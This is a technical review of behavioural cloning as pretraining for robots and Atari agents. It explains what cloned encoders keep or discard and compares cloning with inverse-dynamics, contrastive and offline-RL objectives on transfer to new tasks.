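# Behavioural cloning as pretraining: what it learns and how well it transfers to new tasks

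## Behavioural cloning, pretraining and transfer

Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a neural network to act by imitation. A demonstrator, usually a person but sometimes another program, performs a task while a computer records what the demonstrator observes and does. The network then learns, by supervised learning, to predict the action from the observation. BC is the simplest form of imitation learning and one of the oldest. Dean Pomerleau applied it to driving in the late 1980s, and engineers have since used it for robot arms and video games. Language models also fit this description, since they learn to predict a writer's next word from the words before it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats text generation as a case of imitation alongside robot control.

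BC is also used for pretraining. Researchers train a network to clone many demonstrations, then reuse all or part of it for a task the demonstrations did not cover. How much transfers depends on what the network had to learn to predict the demonstrated actions and how much of that the new task requires.

### Observations, policies and tasks

At each step $t$, an agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image or a game screen, and takes an action $a_t$, such as a button press or a movement of a robot's joints. The environment then changes according to its dynamics, the rules or physics that determine what follows from a given state and action. An observation usually shows only part of the state. For example, a photograph of a cup does not show its weight. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, gives the probability of each action for each observation. A reward is a number that scores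 a step, and reinforcement learning (RL) looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

The meaning of "task" is less settled. *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna, 2023) keeps the dynamics fixed across tasks and varies only the starting situation and the reward, so opening a door and closing it are two tasks in the same world. In research on Atari games, each game counts as a task, and games differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards. The wider definition, in which a task includes starting situations, reward and dynamics, covers both uses.

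A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and the actions taken in response. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, reserve the word for records that include the actions, as opposed to plain video. A demonstration for BC contains no rewards, so nothing in it distinguishes good decisions from poor ones. It also records only the action the demonstrator took. If a driver turns right at a crossroads, the label is "right", even if turning left would have been nearly as good.

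### The loss

When the actions are discrete, BC is a classification problem, and the usual loss is cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. The penalty for one example is 0 if the network gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if it gave a probability of 0.5. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. In the Atari experiments in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020), the network chooses among 18 joystick and button combinations. In the paper's keyboard games, it predicts separately for each key whether the player is holding that key down.

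When the actions are continuous, as with the position of a robot's gripper, the common choice is squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\lVert a - \pi_\theta(o)\rVert^2\big]$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta(o)$ is a single predicted action. The first formula reduces to squared error, up to constants, if one assumes that actions scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width. That assumption causes problems when demonstrators do different things in the same situation. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cup that one person grasps by the handle and another by the rim. The prediction with the least squared error lies between the two and may grasp nothing, whereas a classifier could give each grasp half the probability. Many recent robot policies therefore use diffusion or flow-matching losses,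 which train a network to turn random noise into one of the demonstrated actions. These policies are still BC because the demonstrator's action is still the target.

Both losses measure prediction on the demonstrator's own observations, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean better performance. Kanervisto and colleagues saw the training loss keep falling after game scores had stopped rising.

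### Encoder, head and adaptation

Most work on transfer divides the network into an encoder $\phi$, which turns the observation into features (a list or grid of numbers), and a much smaller head $h$, which turns the features into an action, so that $\pi_\theta(o) = h(\phi(o))$. In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) use a 50-layer image network, ResNet-50, as the encoder. It takes four successive game frames of 84 by 84 pixels and produces a 6-by-6 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. A "neck" compresses the grid to 512 numbers, and a separate final layer for each game turns those into action scores. Kim and colleagues retrain the neck and final layer together on every new game, so for transfer both count as part of the head.

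Pretraining with BC and then adapting with a frozen encoder takes two steps, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues write, in slightly different notation, as

$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi}\,\min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{pre}}}\lVert a - h(\phi(o))\rVert^2, \qquad \hat h = \arg\min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{new}}}\lVert a - h(\hat\phi(o))\rVert^2 .$$

The researchers first train the encoder and head together on the large pretraining set. They then discard the head, freeze the encoder's weights and train a new head on a small set from the new task. In their simulated tests, mostly of robot manipulation, the standard pretraining sets contain 450 to 10,000 demonstrations, and the new-task sets contain two to ten. This imbalance is the reason for pretraining. With plenty of data from the new task, a network trained from scratch can catch up, and the choice of pretraining method matters less.

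Freezing the encoder gives a clean test of its features. If the encoder produces identical features for two observations, no head can distinguish them, however long it trains. Updating all the weights removes that restriction, because the encoder can learn from the new data what it previously left out. But the final score then reflects the adaptation data as well as the pretraining, and the network may lose earlier abilities. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an intermediate option that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them.

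### Features and behaviour

Behavioural cloning can transfer either the learned features or the policy itself. The frozen-encoder procedure transfers only the features, because it replaces the old head with a randomly initialised one and so loses the cloned behaviour. The alternative is to keep the whole network, so that the cloned policy acts on the new task from the first step and is then trained further. Game researchers have started RL agents this way, using policies cloned from human players. Robot developers often do something similar. According to the *Physical AI* survey, for example, the model π0 first learns from the demonstrations of many different robots and then trains further on selected data for a particular job.

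A cloned policy's features can be useful for a new task even when its behaviour is not, and vice versa. For example, a robot that has learned by cloning to put a carrot on a plate will carry it to the wrong place when the new task is to put it in the sink, but the new task still needs features that locate the carrot and the gripper. Conversely, a policy with narrow features may still be an excellent starting point for a task that differs only slightly from the old one. Reusing the policy also requires its outputs to remain meaningful in the new task, and a button that fires in one game may make the player jump in another. A poor result with a frozen encoder and a new head is therefore evidence against the features, but it does not show how well the policy would have worked as a starting point.

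### How new the new task is

Kim and colleagues sort their tests by distance from the pretraining data, which comes from 50 Atari games:

- **The same task in new situations.** The network adapts to one of the 50 games it has already seen.
- **A similar task that looks different.** Ten further games belong to the same genres (mazes, tracking, vertical and horizontal shooting) but have other graphics and scoring. *Space Invaders* is in the pretraining set, for instance, and *Assault*, another shooting game, is not.
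- **A task with new mechanics.** Five games work in ways the pretraining games do not. *Human Cannonball* involves a projectile moving against gravity, and *Klax* involves matching and stacking colours.

They considered using alternative modes of the original games for the middle group but decided these were too similar to the originals, which would have been like testing a cleaning robot in the same house with different-coloured furniture.

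In robotics, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes to a base task by what they affect. A change is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A new tablecloth under the carrot and plate is only a visual change. A heavier carrot that looks the same is a behavioural change, and moving the carrot is both. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) compares a test with the whole training set instead of a single base task. Under its definition, a test requires behavioural generalisation when no demonstration in the set matches the behaviour needed, so the same test can require it of one network but not of another trained on different data.

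The Atari grouping omits a case that matters for robots, which is a new goal in a familiar world. Brandfonbrener and colleagues pretrain on opening, closing and unlocking a door, then adapt to a different door task. The physics stay the same, but the right actions change. This test is harder than a change in appearance, but it doesn't involve unfamiliar dynamics as *Klax* does.

The usual criticism of BC is that errors compound even on the demonstrated task. A small mistake takes the cloned policy to a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has no training and errs again. Textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) call the mismatch between training and deployment states covariate shift. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic bound, in which a policy that errs with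 probability $\varepsilon$ on the demonstrator's states can incur up to $T^2\varepsilon$ extra task loss over $T$ steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the bound is 10, whereas independent errors would add up to 0.1. Their remedy, DAgger, has the expert label the states that the learner reaches and retrains on all the data collected so far. The task loss then grows linearly with $T$ if the expert could recover quickly from a mistake. Without DAgger, growth can be slower or faster than quadratic, depending on the setting. Foster and colleagues prove that BC with the cross-entropy loss can achieve linear growth without further help from the expert, if the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one policy for all time steps, chosen from a class that contains the expert's policy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when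 Actions are Continuous*, prove that with continuous actions the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. Diffusion policies, committing to several actions at a time, or more widely spread demonstrations can reduce the damage. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) still treats compounding error as the main limit on BC for manipulation.

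Transfer is a separate problem from drift. Extra demonstrations from the states a policy drifts into can repair its performance on the old task, but they may teach it nothing about a new one. An encoder could support flawless play of *Space Invaders* and still omit the colours needed to play *Klax*. For transfer to similar-looking tasks and to new mechanics, what the network had to predict during pretraining matters more than these extra demonstrations.

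### What different objectives predict

BC has several alternatives as a pretraining objective. They can use the same encoder and even the same dataset, but they differ in the network's inputs and the outputs it is trained to produce.

| Objective | What the network sees | What it predicts | Version that Kim and colleagues trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image contrast | One altered copy of an image | Which features belong to another altered copy of the same image | CURL |
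| Masked reconstruction | An image with most of its content hidden | The missing pixels | MAE |
| Temporal contrast | The current image | Which features belong to an image from shortly afterwards | ATC |
| Forward dynamics | The current observation and the action or actions that follow | The next observation or observations, or their features | SPR |
| Inverse dynamics | An observation and a later one | The action taken between them | IDM |
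| Behavioural cloning | The current observation | The action the demonstrator took | BC |
| Offline reinforcement learning | The current observation, with recorded actions, rewards and later observations for training | The long-run reward to expect from each action | CQL |

The contrastive methods need a little explanation, because they do not reconstruct anything. Let $y$ be the network's prediction from the first image, $q^{+}$ the features of the matching image, and $q_j$ the features of the other images in the batch. The loss is

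$$-\log \frac{\exp(y\cdot q^{+})}{\exp(y\cdot q^{+}) + \sum_j \exp(y\cdot q_j)} .$$

The contrastive loss is small when the prediction lies much closer to its match than to the other samples. For image contrast, the match is the same frame, shifted slightly and changed in intensity. For temporal contrast in Kim and colleagues' setup, the match is the frame three steps later, so features that capture where things are moving help to identify it.

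In offline RL, the data does not directly contain the training target. The network estimates the value of an action, and training brings that estimate closer to the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the value available from the next observation. Conservative Q-learning (CQL in the table) also lowers the estimated values of actions that are not in the dataset, because no recorded outcome could correct an overestimate. Decision Transformer, which Kim and colleagues also test, is a borderline case between offline RL and BC because it predicts the recorded action but receives the total reward still to come as an extra input.

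Kim and colleagues group these methods by the data they use: single images, video, demonstrations with actions, and trajectories with rewards. BC falls in the same group as forward and inverse dynamics because all three need recorded actions. BC predicts the action from the current observation alone, while inverse dynamics predicts it from both the current observation and the next one. Forward dynamics takes the action as an input and predicts what happens next. An average score for the group therefore combines three different prediction problems, so measuring BC's contribution requires its individual results.

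## What predicting actions requires a network to represent

An encoder trained by BC has to keep any information in the observation that helps predict the demonstrator's next action. The loss doesn't require it to keep anything else.

Let $\pi_E(a \mid o)$ be the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ when the recorded observation is $o$. With a flexible enough head and logarithms to base 2, the lowest cross-entropy loss that an encoder $\phi$ allows is

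$$\min_h L = H(a \mid \phi(o)) = H(a \mid o) + \big[\,I(a;o) - I(a;\phi(o))\,\big].$$

$H(a \mid o)$ is the demonstrator's unpredictability given the observation, in bits, and no encoder can reduce it. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one variable provides about another. The term in square brackets is therefore the information about actions that the encoder has discarded. When this term is zero, the encoder is sufficient for BC, and keeping or discarding other information doesn't change the loss.

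Many encoders are sufficient. The coarsest one merges two observations whenever the demonstrator has the same action distribution in both, $\pi_E(\cdot \mid o_1) = \pi_E(\cdot \mid o_2)$. Statisticians call its output a minimal sufficient statistic, a term that *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies to cloned robot policies. This output gives an exact definition of task-specific information, because it identifies the demonstrator's action distribution and nothing more. The rest of the observation includes task-agnostic information, such as where other objects are, and exogenous information, such as a moving background.

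Squared error requires even less, because only the demonstrator's average action matters. If drivers swerve left and right around a post equally often, an encoder could represent that scene the same way as an empty road without increasing the loss.

### A grid with two blocks

Suppose a 5-by-5 grid contains a robot, a red block and a blue block. The blocks never move, and the robot can step left, right, up or down. An expert always moves the robot to the red block, first sideways and then vertically, and the demonstration ends when the robot arrives. The robot and the red block start in different cells, while the blue block can start anywhere, even in the same cell as the robot or the red block.

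There are 25 × 24 × 25 = 15,000 starting layouts. If all are equally common, identifying a layout takes about 13.9 bits. Identifying one of four moves takes at most 2 bits, and identifying the expert's first move takes only about 1.65, because that move is sideways in five layouts out of six.

The coarsest sufficient encoder has four outputs, one for each move. It discards the robot's cell, the distance to the red block and the position of the blue block, which alone accounts for 4.6 bits of information. The cloned policy still walks to the red block perfectly.

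Suppose the new task is to walk to the blue block, and this encoder stays frozen. A layout with the blue block on the robot's left can produce the same features as a layout with it on the right. The best possible head picks the correct first move in about 59% of layouts, against 42% for a head that ignores the observation. This small advantage comes from the walls, because a robot with the red block to its right is more likely to be near the left edge, so the blue block is probably to its right too. More demonstrations of the new task cannot raise the 59%, because the frozen features lack the information needed to do better.

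An encoder that records all three positions would let a new head learn the blue task perfectly from its features. But it would reach the same BC loss as the other encoder, so the loss does not favour either one.

A less predictable expert would change this only a little. If the expert chose at random between sideways and vertical steps whenever both led towards the red block, the encoder would have to distinguish eight bearings instead of four moves. It would need more information about the red block but still none about the blue one. Demonstrations of walking to the blue block would make its position relevant, although mixing the two goals without labels causes other problems.

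### Features that preserve values or dynamics

Research on which states a learner can safely merge predates deep learning. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) organised earlier answers into five types of abstraction. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an RL problem, with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A companion paper on transfer, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), lists what each type guarantees. The table orders the types from finest to coarsest, and its last column covers Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the value of each action from experience.

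| States may merge if they share | Planning with merged states | Q-learning with merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities between merged groups | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of each action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The optimal value of each action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the best-valued actions are optimal |
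| The best action | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

If the demonstrator is optimal and every state has a single best action, the coarsest encoder for BC is the abstraction in the last row. This abstraction can represent the optimal policy, but it doesn't always retain enough information to learn that policy from rewards, even on the demonstrated task. In the grid, the "right" group includes layouts where the red block is one step away and layouts where it is eight steps away. Moving right has a different value in each, and a learner that is given only the group has to average those values.

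Walsh and colleagues show how this affects transfer, using a small example world where a state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Preserving optimal values requires both coordinates and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates, and preserving the best action alone requires only the horizontal one. When they reuse that last abstraction on related problems, planning produces suboptimal policies, though they say policy search, which looks for a good policy without estimating values, may still work. Coarse BC features are thus a bigger risk when adaptation involves learning values than when it involves cloning a similar expert again.

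Preserving values does not guarantee transfer either. The optimal values for reaching the red block do not depend on the blue block at all. Even the finest abstraction in the table can drop it. As the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines that abstraction, two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ merge if, for every action $a$ and every merged group $\bar{s}'$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in \bar{s}'} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in \bar{s}'} T(s' \mid s_2,a),$$

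where $R$ is the reward and $T$ the transition probability. If only the red block brings a reward, layouts that differ only in the blue block's position meet both conditions. The blue block's position has to stay in the features only if some reward depends on it, or if the features must predict the next layout itself and not just its group.

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) call features $\pi^*$-sufficient for a set of reward functions if states with the same features have the same optimal policy under every reward in the set. $Q^*$-sufficiency also requires these states to have the same optimal value for every action. The coarsest encoder for an optimal demonstrator is $\pi^*$-sufficient for the demonstrated reward, but not necessarily for any other.

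Rakelly and colleagues analyse two of the main alternatives to BC, though not BC itself, assuming perfect optimisation and data that covers every state. Under these assumptions, features that maximise the information the current features and action give about the next features are sufficient for every reward that depends on the state. However, these features must include everything predictable, whether or not it is relevant. Features that maximise the information a later state gives about the action, which is the aim of inverse dynamics, are not guaranteed to be sufficient. In a small counterexample, merging two states leaves the inverse objective at its maximum but halves the return that planning can achieve, from 1.0 to 0.5. Requiring the features to predict the immediate reward as well does not fix this.

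The same weakness appeared in a simple video game in which a paddle moves sideways to catch falling fruit. Rakelly and colleagues pretrained encoders on 50,000 transitions from random play, froze them and trained RL agents on their features. Agents using the inverse-dynamics encoder learned more slowly and reached lower returns, and a decoder trained on its features located the fruit poorly. The player controls the paddle but not the fruit, so the encoder can work out which way the paddle moved without representing the fruit's position. The forward-dynamics encoder worked well, and adding coloured circles to the background widened the gap between the two encoders.

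### The argument against BC pretraining

The case against BC as pretraining for different tasks has four premises:

1. Predicting demonstrated actions requires only action-relevant information.
2. Trained networks do drop the rest.
3. New tasks need what the networks dropped.
4. Adaptation cannot recover it cheaply.

The first premise follows from the loss, but how much it matters depends on the demonstrations, because more of the scene is relevant to some action when the demonstrated tasks are more varied. Whether the third holds depends on the new task. For example, walking to the red block from an unfamiliar cell requires nothing that the grid encoder dropped, except perhaps distance if the robot must learn values. The fourth is certain if a frozen encoder has merged observations that the robot must distinguish in the new task. If all the weights can change, it depends on how much new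 data relearning takes.

The second premise may not hold, because a network that can drop information does not necessarily do so. A randomly initialised encoder normally produces different features for layouts with different blue-block positions, and BC training does not directly penalise keeping that difference. Bai and colleagues likewise note that ordinary BC does not restrict a robot policy's features, so they can contain redundant information from the input. Limited network width, regularisation or the path that training takes may still remove some of this information.

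An encoder can also keep information in a form that is hard to use. If moving the blue block changes the features only slightly, a head trained on unlimited data could learn to amplify the change, but one trained on ten demonstrations might miss it. When the new task has little data, the effect could be much the same as if the encoder had discarded the block's position.

### Cloning compared with inverse models

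Comparing BC with an objective designed to capture everything the agent controls helps show what BC leaves out. *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) splits the hidden state into an agent-centric part $s$, which changes deterministically with the agent's actions, and an exogenous part $e$, which changes on its own. The reward depends only on $s$ and the action. The paper's method, ACRO, is a multi-step version of inverse dynamics. It trains an encoder to predict the action $a_t$ from the features of the current observation and of one $k$ steps later, with $k$ chosen at random.

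They describe a strength and a weakness of BC. If the demonstrator ignores the exogenous part, the best action predictor can ignore it too, so BC features need not include it. In a limited dataset, though, a background detail can still happen to predict the action. The weakness is that BC "generally fails to learn agent-centric latent state", because the demonstrator's choices need not depend on everything the agent can control.

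An ablation tests this by removing inputs from ACRO. Removing the later observation turns ACRO into BC, and fixing $k$ at 1 turns it into ordinary one-step inverse dynamics. Islam and colleagues froze each encoder and trained an offline RL agent on its features, using recordings from a random policy, an expert and the training history of a moderately skilled agent ("medium-replay"). The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over five runs.

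| Pretraining inputs | Random | Medium-replay | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and later observation (ACRO) | 82.9 ± 5.5 | 228.8 ± 50.1 | 525.8 ± 89.0 |
| Current and next observation (one-step inverse) | 94.7 ± 7.9 | 241.0 ± 9.9 | 187.5 ± 33.8 |
| Current observation only (BC) | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 229.4 ± 64.7 | 496.8 ± 100.2 |

BC fails completely on random data because random actions do not depend on the observation, so $I(a;o) = 0$ and an encoder with a constant output already achieves the lowest possible loss. The inverse objectives can still train the encoder because a later observation reveals which action the agent took. On the other two datasets, the differences between BC and ACRO are well within the spread between runs.

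The tie on expert data has a theoretical explanation. Suppose that one fixed, deterministic expert produced all the data and ignored exogenous information. The current state then determines the action with certainty, and a later observation has nothing to add:

$$p(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+k}) = p(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Islam and colleagues describe ACRO and BC as equivalent in this case. The two objectives have the same best predictions, but different features can support them. Any encoder sufficient for BC is then also sufficient for the inverse objective, but the reverse may not be true. A robot hand's joint positions in two successive images can be enough to predict how it moved, so the inverse encoder need not represent the object the hand was reaching for. That may be why the one-step inverse encoder scored 187.5 on expert data while BC scored 496.8, even though the equation also holds for $k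 = 1$.

This explanation doesn't apply to the medium-replay tie, because those recordings come from an agent whose policy kept changing. BC can therefore match ACRO outside the conditions of the proof. But every comparison in the table reuses the features for the task that produced the recordings, so the ablation shows when BC features support that task, not whether they would support another.

An inverse encoder might not help with the blue-block task either, because the robot can't move the blocks, so the only controllable state in the grid is the robot's own cell. In a separate experiment, Islam and colleagues trained ACRO on 500,000 samples from each of two grid worlds, one where the agent could push a block and one where it could pull it. The features captured the positions of both the block and the agent. By contrast, the fruit in the catching game and the fixed blocks in the grid matter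 for rewards, but the agent can't control them.

Multi-step inverse models can miss part of even the controllable state. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, argued that such a model recovers all of it if the gap between observations can be as long as the diameter $D$, the longest of the shortest paths between any two states. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found counterexamples and showed that the required gap can be up to $2D^2 + D$ steps. For the 5-by-5 grid, which has a diameter of 8, that bound is 136 steps. If the dynamics are periodic, as when a robot always alternates between the dark and light squares of a chessboard, no gap is long enough to guarantee success. Adding a forward dynamics objective, which trains the encoder to predict its own next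 features, restores the guarantee.

*Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs* (Wu, Evans and colleagues, 2024) describes another failure, which arises when the network needs past observations to work out the current state. If the encoder of the later observation also receives everything that came before it, it can store a record of past actions. The network can then predict the right action from that record, even if its features don't represent the full state. The paper's remedy is to hide the steps between the earlier and later observations.

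### What cloned networks keep

Examining a network's features gives direct evidence of what it drops. Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, looked for neural collapse, a pattern first found in image classifiers. Late in training, the features of a class's images gather around one point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. If cloned policies do the same, all the layouts that call for moving right should end up with nearly the same features.

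Qi and colleagues measured the clustering of two classes $c$ and $c'$ with

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average feature vector of a class and $\sigma^2$ the variance around it. A value of 0.01 for two equally spread classes means that their centres are ten times as far apart as the typical spread within each class.

Qi and colleagues' first visual test was *Lunar Lander*, a game with four actions. They cloned an RL expert using an 18-layer image network as the encoder, and the features clustered by action, with the measure approaching zero by the end of training. Robot pushing has no ready-made classes because its actions are continuous, and grouping the actions by similarity did not reveal collapse. They instead sorted images into eight classes by the direction in which the object had to move and turn to reach its target.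 With 500 human demonstrations, the features clustered by these classes, as they did in a block-stacking task with 1,000 demonstrations.

This is the closest match to the grid encoder in a trained network, but the collapse is incomplete. When Qi and colleagues divided the pushing positions into 64 or 216 classes instead of eight, the features still clustered, though somewhat less strongly, so the network had kept finer distinctions within each of the eight groups. With only 100 demonstrations, the clustering was weaker. Small differences within a cluster can also carry information about other objects, which the clustering measure does not test for.

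Stronger clustering improved performance on the demonstrated task. Qi and colleagues pretrained the encoder to form the clusters, then trained the whole policy on 100 demonstrations of pushing a letter-shaped block. The final overlap between the block and its target rose from 0.423 to as much as 0.769 for the letter O, and from 0.385 to 0.504 for B. On a real robot, successes rose from five to eight out of ten, and from six to nine in a cluttered scene. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) applies the idea to robot navigation and arranges the classes in order. The pushing tests did not measure whether the more clustered features help with a different goal.

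Bai and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a penalty on the information that features keep about the input:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\beta\, I(x;z) + \lVert \pi(x) - a \rVert^2\big].$$

Here $x$ is the combined inputs after initial processing, $z$ is the features that the policy head receives, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Adding the penalty improved results on simulated manipulation and control benchmarks, which suggests that ordinary BC had left redundant information in the features, though the penalty might also help just as regularisation. Their theory gives a reason to compress the features, because the bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks as the features keep less information. But the bound assumes that test data comes from the same distribution as the training data. If the new task is to find the blue block, the policy needs information that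 was redundant before.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a specific quantity from a network's fixed features. If the probe succeeds, the features contain that information, but if it fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe cannot use. Attention maps are less specific because they indicate only which parts of an image a network responds to.

Most of the recent probing work is on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a vision-language model and learn robot actions by BC. It therefore shows what cloning does to features that earlier training produced, rather than what cloning builds from scratch. Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (*From Recovery to Drop-off*, 2026) compared the vision-language model Molmo2-ER with MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a robot model built from it. They trained identical probes at all 36 layers of both models to estimate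 depth, the distance from the camera to each point in an image. The score was the share of pixels whose estimate came within a factor of 1.25 of a reference depth. The robot model scored lower at every layer, and the gap was widest at the last one, where it scored 0.506 and Molmo2-ER scored 0.752.

The same experiment shows that information can remain in a network even when a probe scores poorly. When Hackett and colleagues removed the contributions of the MLP blocks in the last three layers of the robot model, the final score rose from 0.506 to 0.584. Removing those contributions could not have created depth information, so some of it must still have been present but hard for the probe to read. Depth is useful for manipulation, so the drop in score does not simply reflect the removal of irrelevant detail. The study covers one pair of models and one set of robot scenes.

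Kachaev and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, also found losses in object recognition. Probes on the robot model OpenVLA classified everyday images less accurately after ordinary action training than before it. In a separate test of eight visual and language skills, OpenVLA did markedly worse on all but colour than the vision-language model it came from.

Cloned models may also hold information about how a scene will change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a linear probe can predict a physical quantity, such as the pose of an object the robot is handling, after a planned sequence of actions. On a version of OpenVLA, linear probes were competitive with much more flexible nonlinear ones, which suggests that information about such outcomes is fairly easy to read from the model's features.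 But the pose of a handled object is already relevant to the robot's actions, so this is weaker evidence about objects that the demonstrators ignore.

Action training does not have to erase the representations a model already has, either. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) adds terms to the training objective that keep the features close to those of the original model. The text features scored 0.91 for similarity to the original's, where 1 means identical structure. Linear probes also predicted the correct action better from this model's features than from those of any other method compared, including standard BC.

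## Transfer to similar and dissimilar Atari games

The Atari Pre-training Benchmark (Atari-PB) by Kim and colleagues is the most direct test of whether new tasks require what BC discards. They pretrained the same network on the same game recordings with a range of objectives, then adapted it to games at three levels of similarity to the recorded ones. If new tasks do require what BC discards, BC should fall behind other objectives as the games become less familiar.

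### Pretraining and adaptation

The recordings come from the training logs of DQN, an RL agent that learned to play 60 Atari games. Each log covers a full training run, divided into 50 stages called checkpoints. For 50 of the games, Kim and colleagues took 10,000 transitions from each of the first ten checkpoints in two separate training runs. A transition is one step of play: an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. That makes 200,000 transitions per game and 10 million in all. These demonstrations come from an agent that was still learning, so they mix poor play with fairly good play.

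All 50 games share one encoder, but each has its own final layer and its own weighting of screen positions, so BC does not require the model to identify the game. The encoder has to support the actions of 50 different tasks, and that variety should favour BC.

To adapt the network to each game, Kim and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new head in one of two ways. The first was cloning on 50,000 frames of expert play. For the familiar and similar games, the expert was a fully trained DQN agent. For the dissimilar games, it was an agent they had trained for 2 million steps with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The second way used Rainbow to train the head from rewards over 50,000 steps of the agent's own play, without demonstrations. They ran everything with three random seeds and averaged each adapted network's score over 100 attempts at the game.

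### Scores after adaptation by cloning

The table gives the results for the objectives introduced earlier. Offline Q-learning appears twice because Kim and colleagues trained one version with squared error (CQL-M) and another with cross-entropy to predict a distribution over future rewards (CQL-D).

| Pretraining objective | 50 familiar games | 10 similar games | 5 dissimilar games |
|---|---|---|---|
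| Offline Q-learning (CQL-M) | 0.330 | 0.203 | 0.390 |
| Offline Q-learning (CQL-D) | 0.316 | 0.192 | 0.486 |
| Forward dynamics (SPR) | 0.266 | 0.158 | 0.396 |
| Inverse dynamics (IDM) | 0.264 | 0.220 | 0.532 |
| Behavioural cloning (BC) | 0.214 | 0.231 | 0.440 |
| Temporal contrast (ATC) | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.537 |
| Image contrast (CURL) | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.355 |
| Masked reconstruction (MAE) | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.264 |
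| None (random encoder) | −0.008 | 0.025 | 0.052 |

On this scale, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of a reference agent:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random play}}{\text{reference agent} - \text{random play}}.$$

Scores are relative to DQN in the first two columns and to the 2-million-step Rainbow agent in the third, so they are comparable only within a column. BC's higher score on dissimilar games (0.440) than on similar ones (0.231) therefore does not mean that it coped better with new mechanics.

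Each column reports the interquartile mean across its games, which is the average of the middle half of scores pooled from every run on every game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend it for RL benchmarks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. An ordinary mean can depend heavily on one game. For example, two of the agents they examined scored more than 50 times the human reference on *James Bond*. The median can be too insensitive, because scores of zero on nearly half the games would not change it.

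On similar games, BC has the highest score of all eleven pretraining methods in the full results, and it beats ATC on seven of the ten games. Its margin over the other leading methods is small. Decision Transformer is slightly ahead on the optimality gap, which averages how far each run falls short of 1 (0.740, against 0.748 for BC; lower is better). Still, features learned by cloning clearly transferred to games with new graphics and scoring rules.

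On dissimilar games, which have new mechanics, BC loses its lead and drops to sixth. It still scores about four fifths as high as ATC and more than eight times as high as the random encoder, so its features keep most of their value.

### Task-agnostic and task-specific features

Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that during pretraining a model learns task-agnostic features from images and video, such as where objects are and how they move, and task-specific features from actions and rewards, such as which object the player controls. In their view, the task-agnostic features help on any task, while the task-specific ones help only while the task stays similar. In their conference slides, they recommend pretraining with rewards if the new tasks will be identical, with demonstrations if they will be similar, and with video if they may be new or are unknown.

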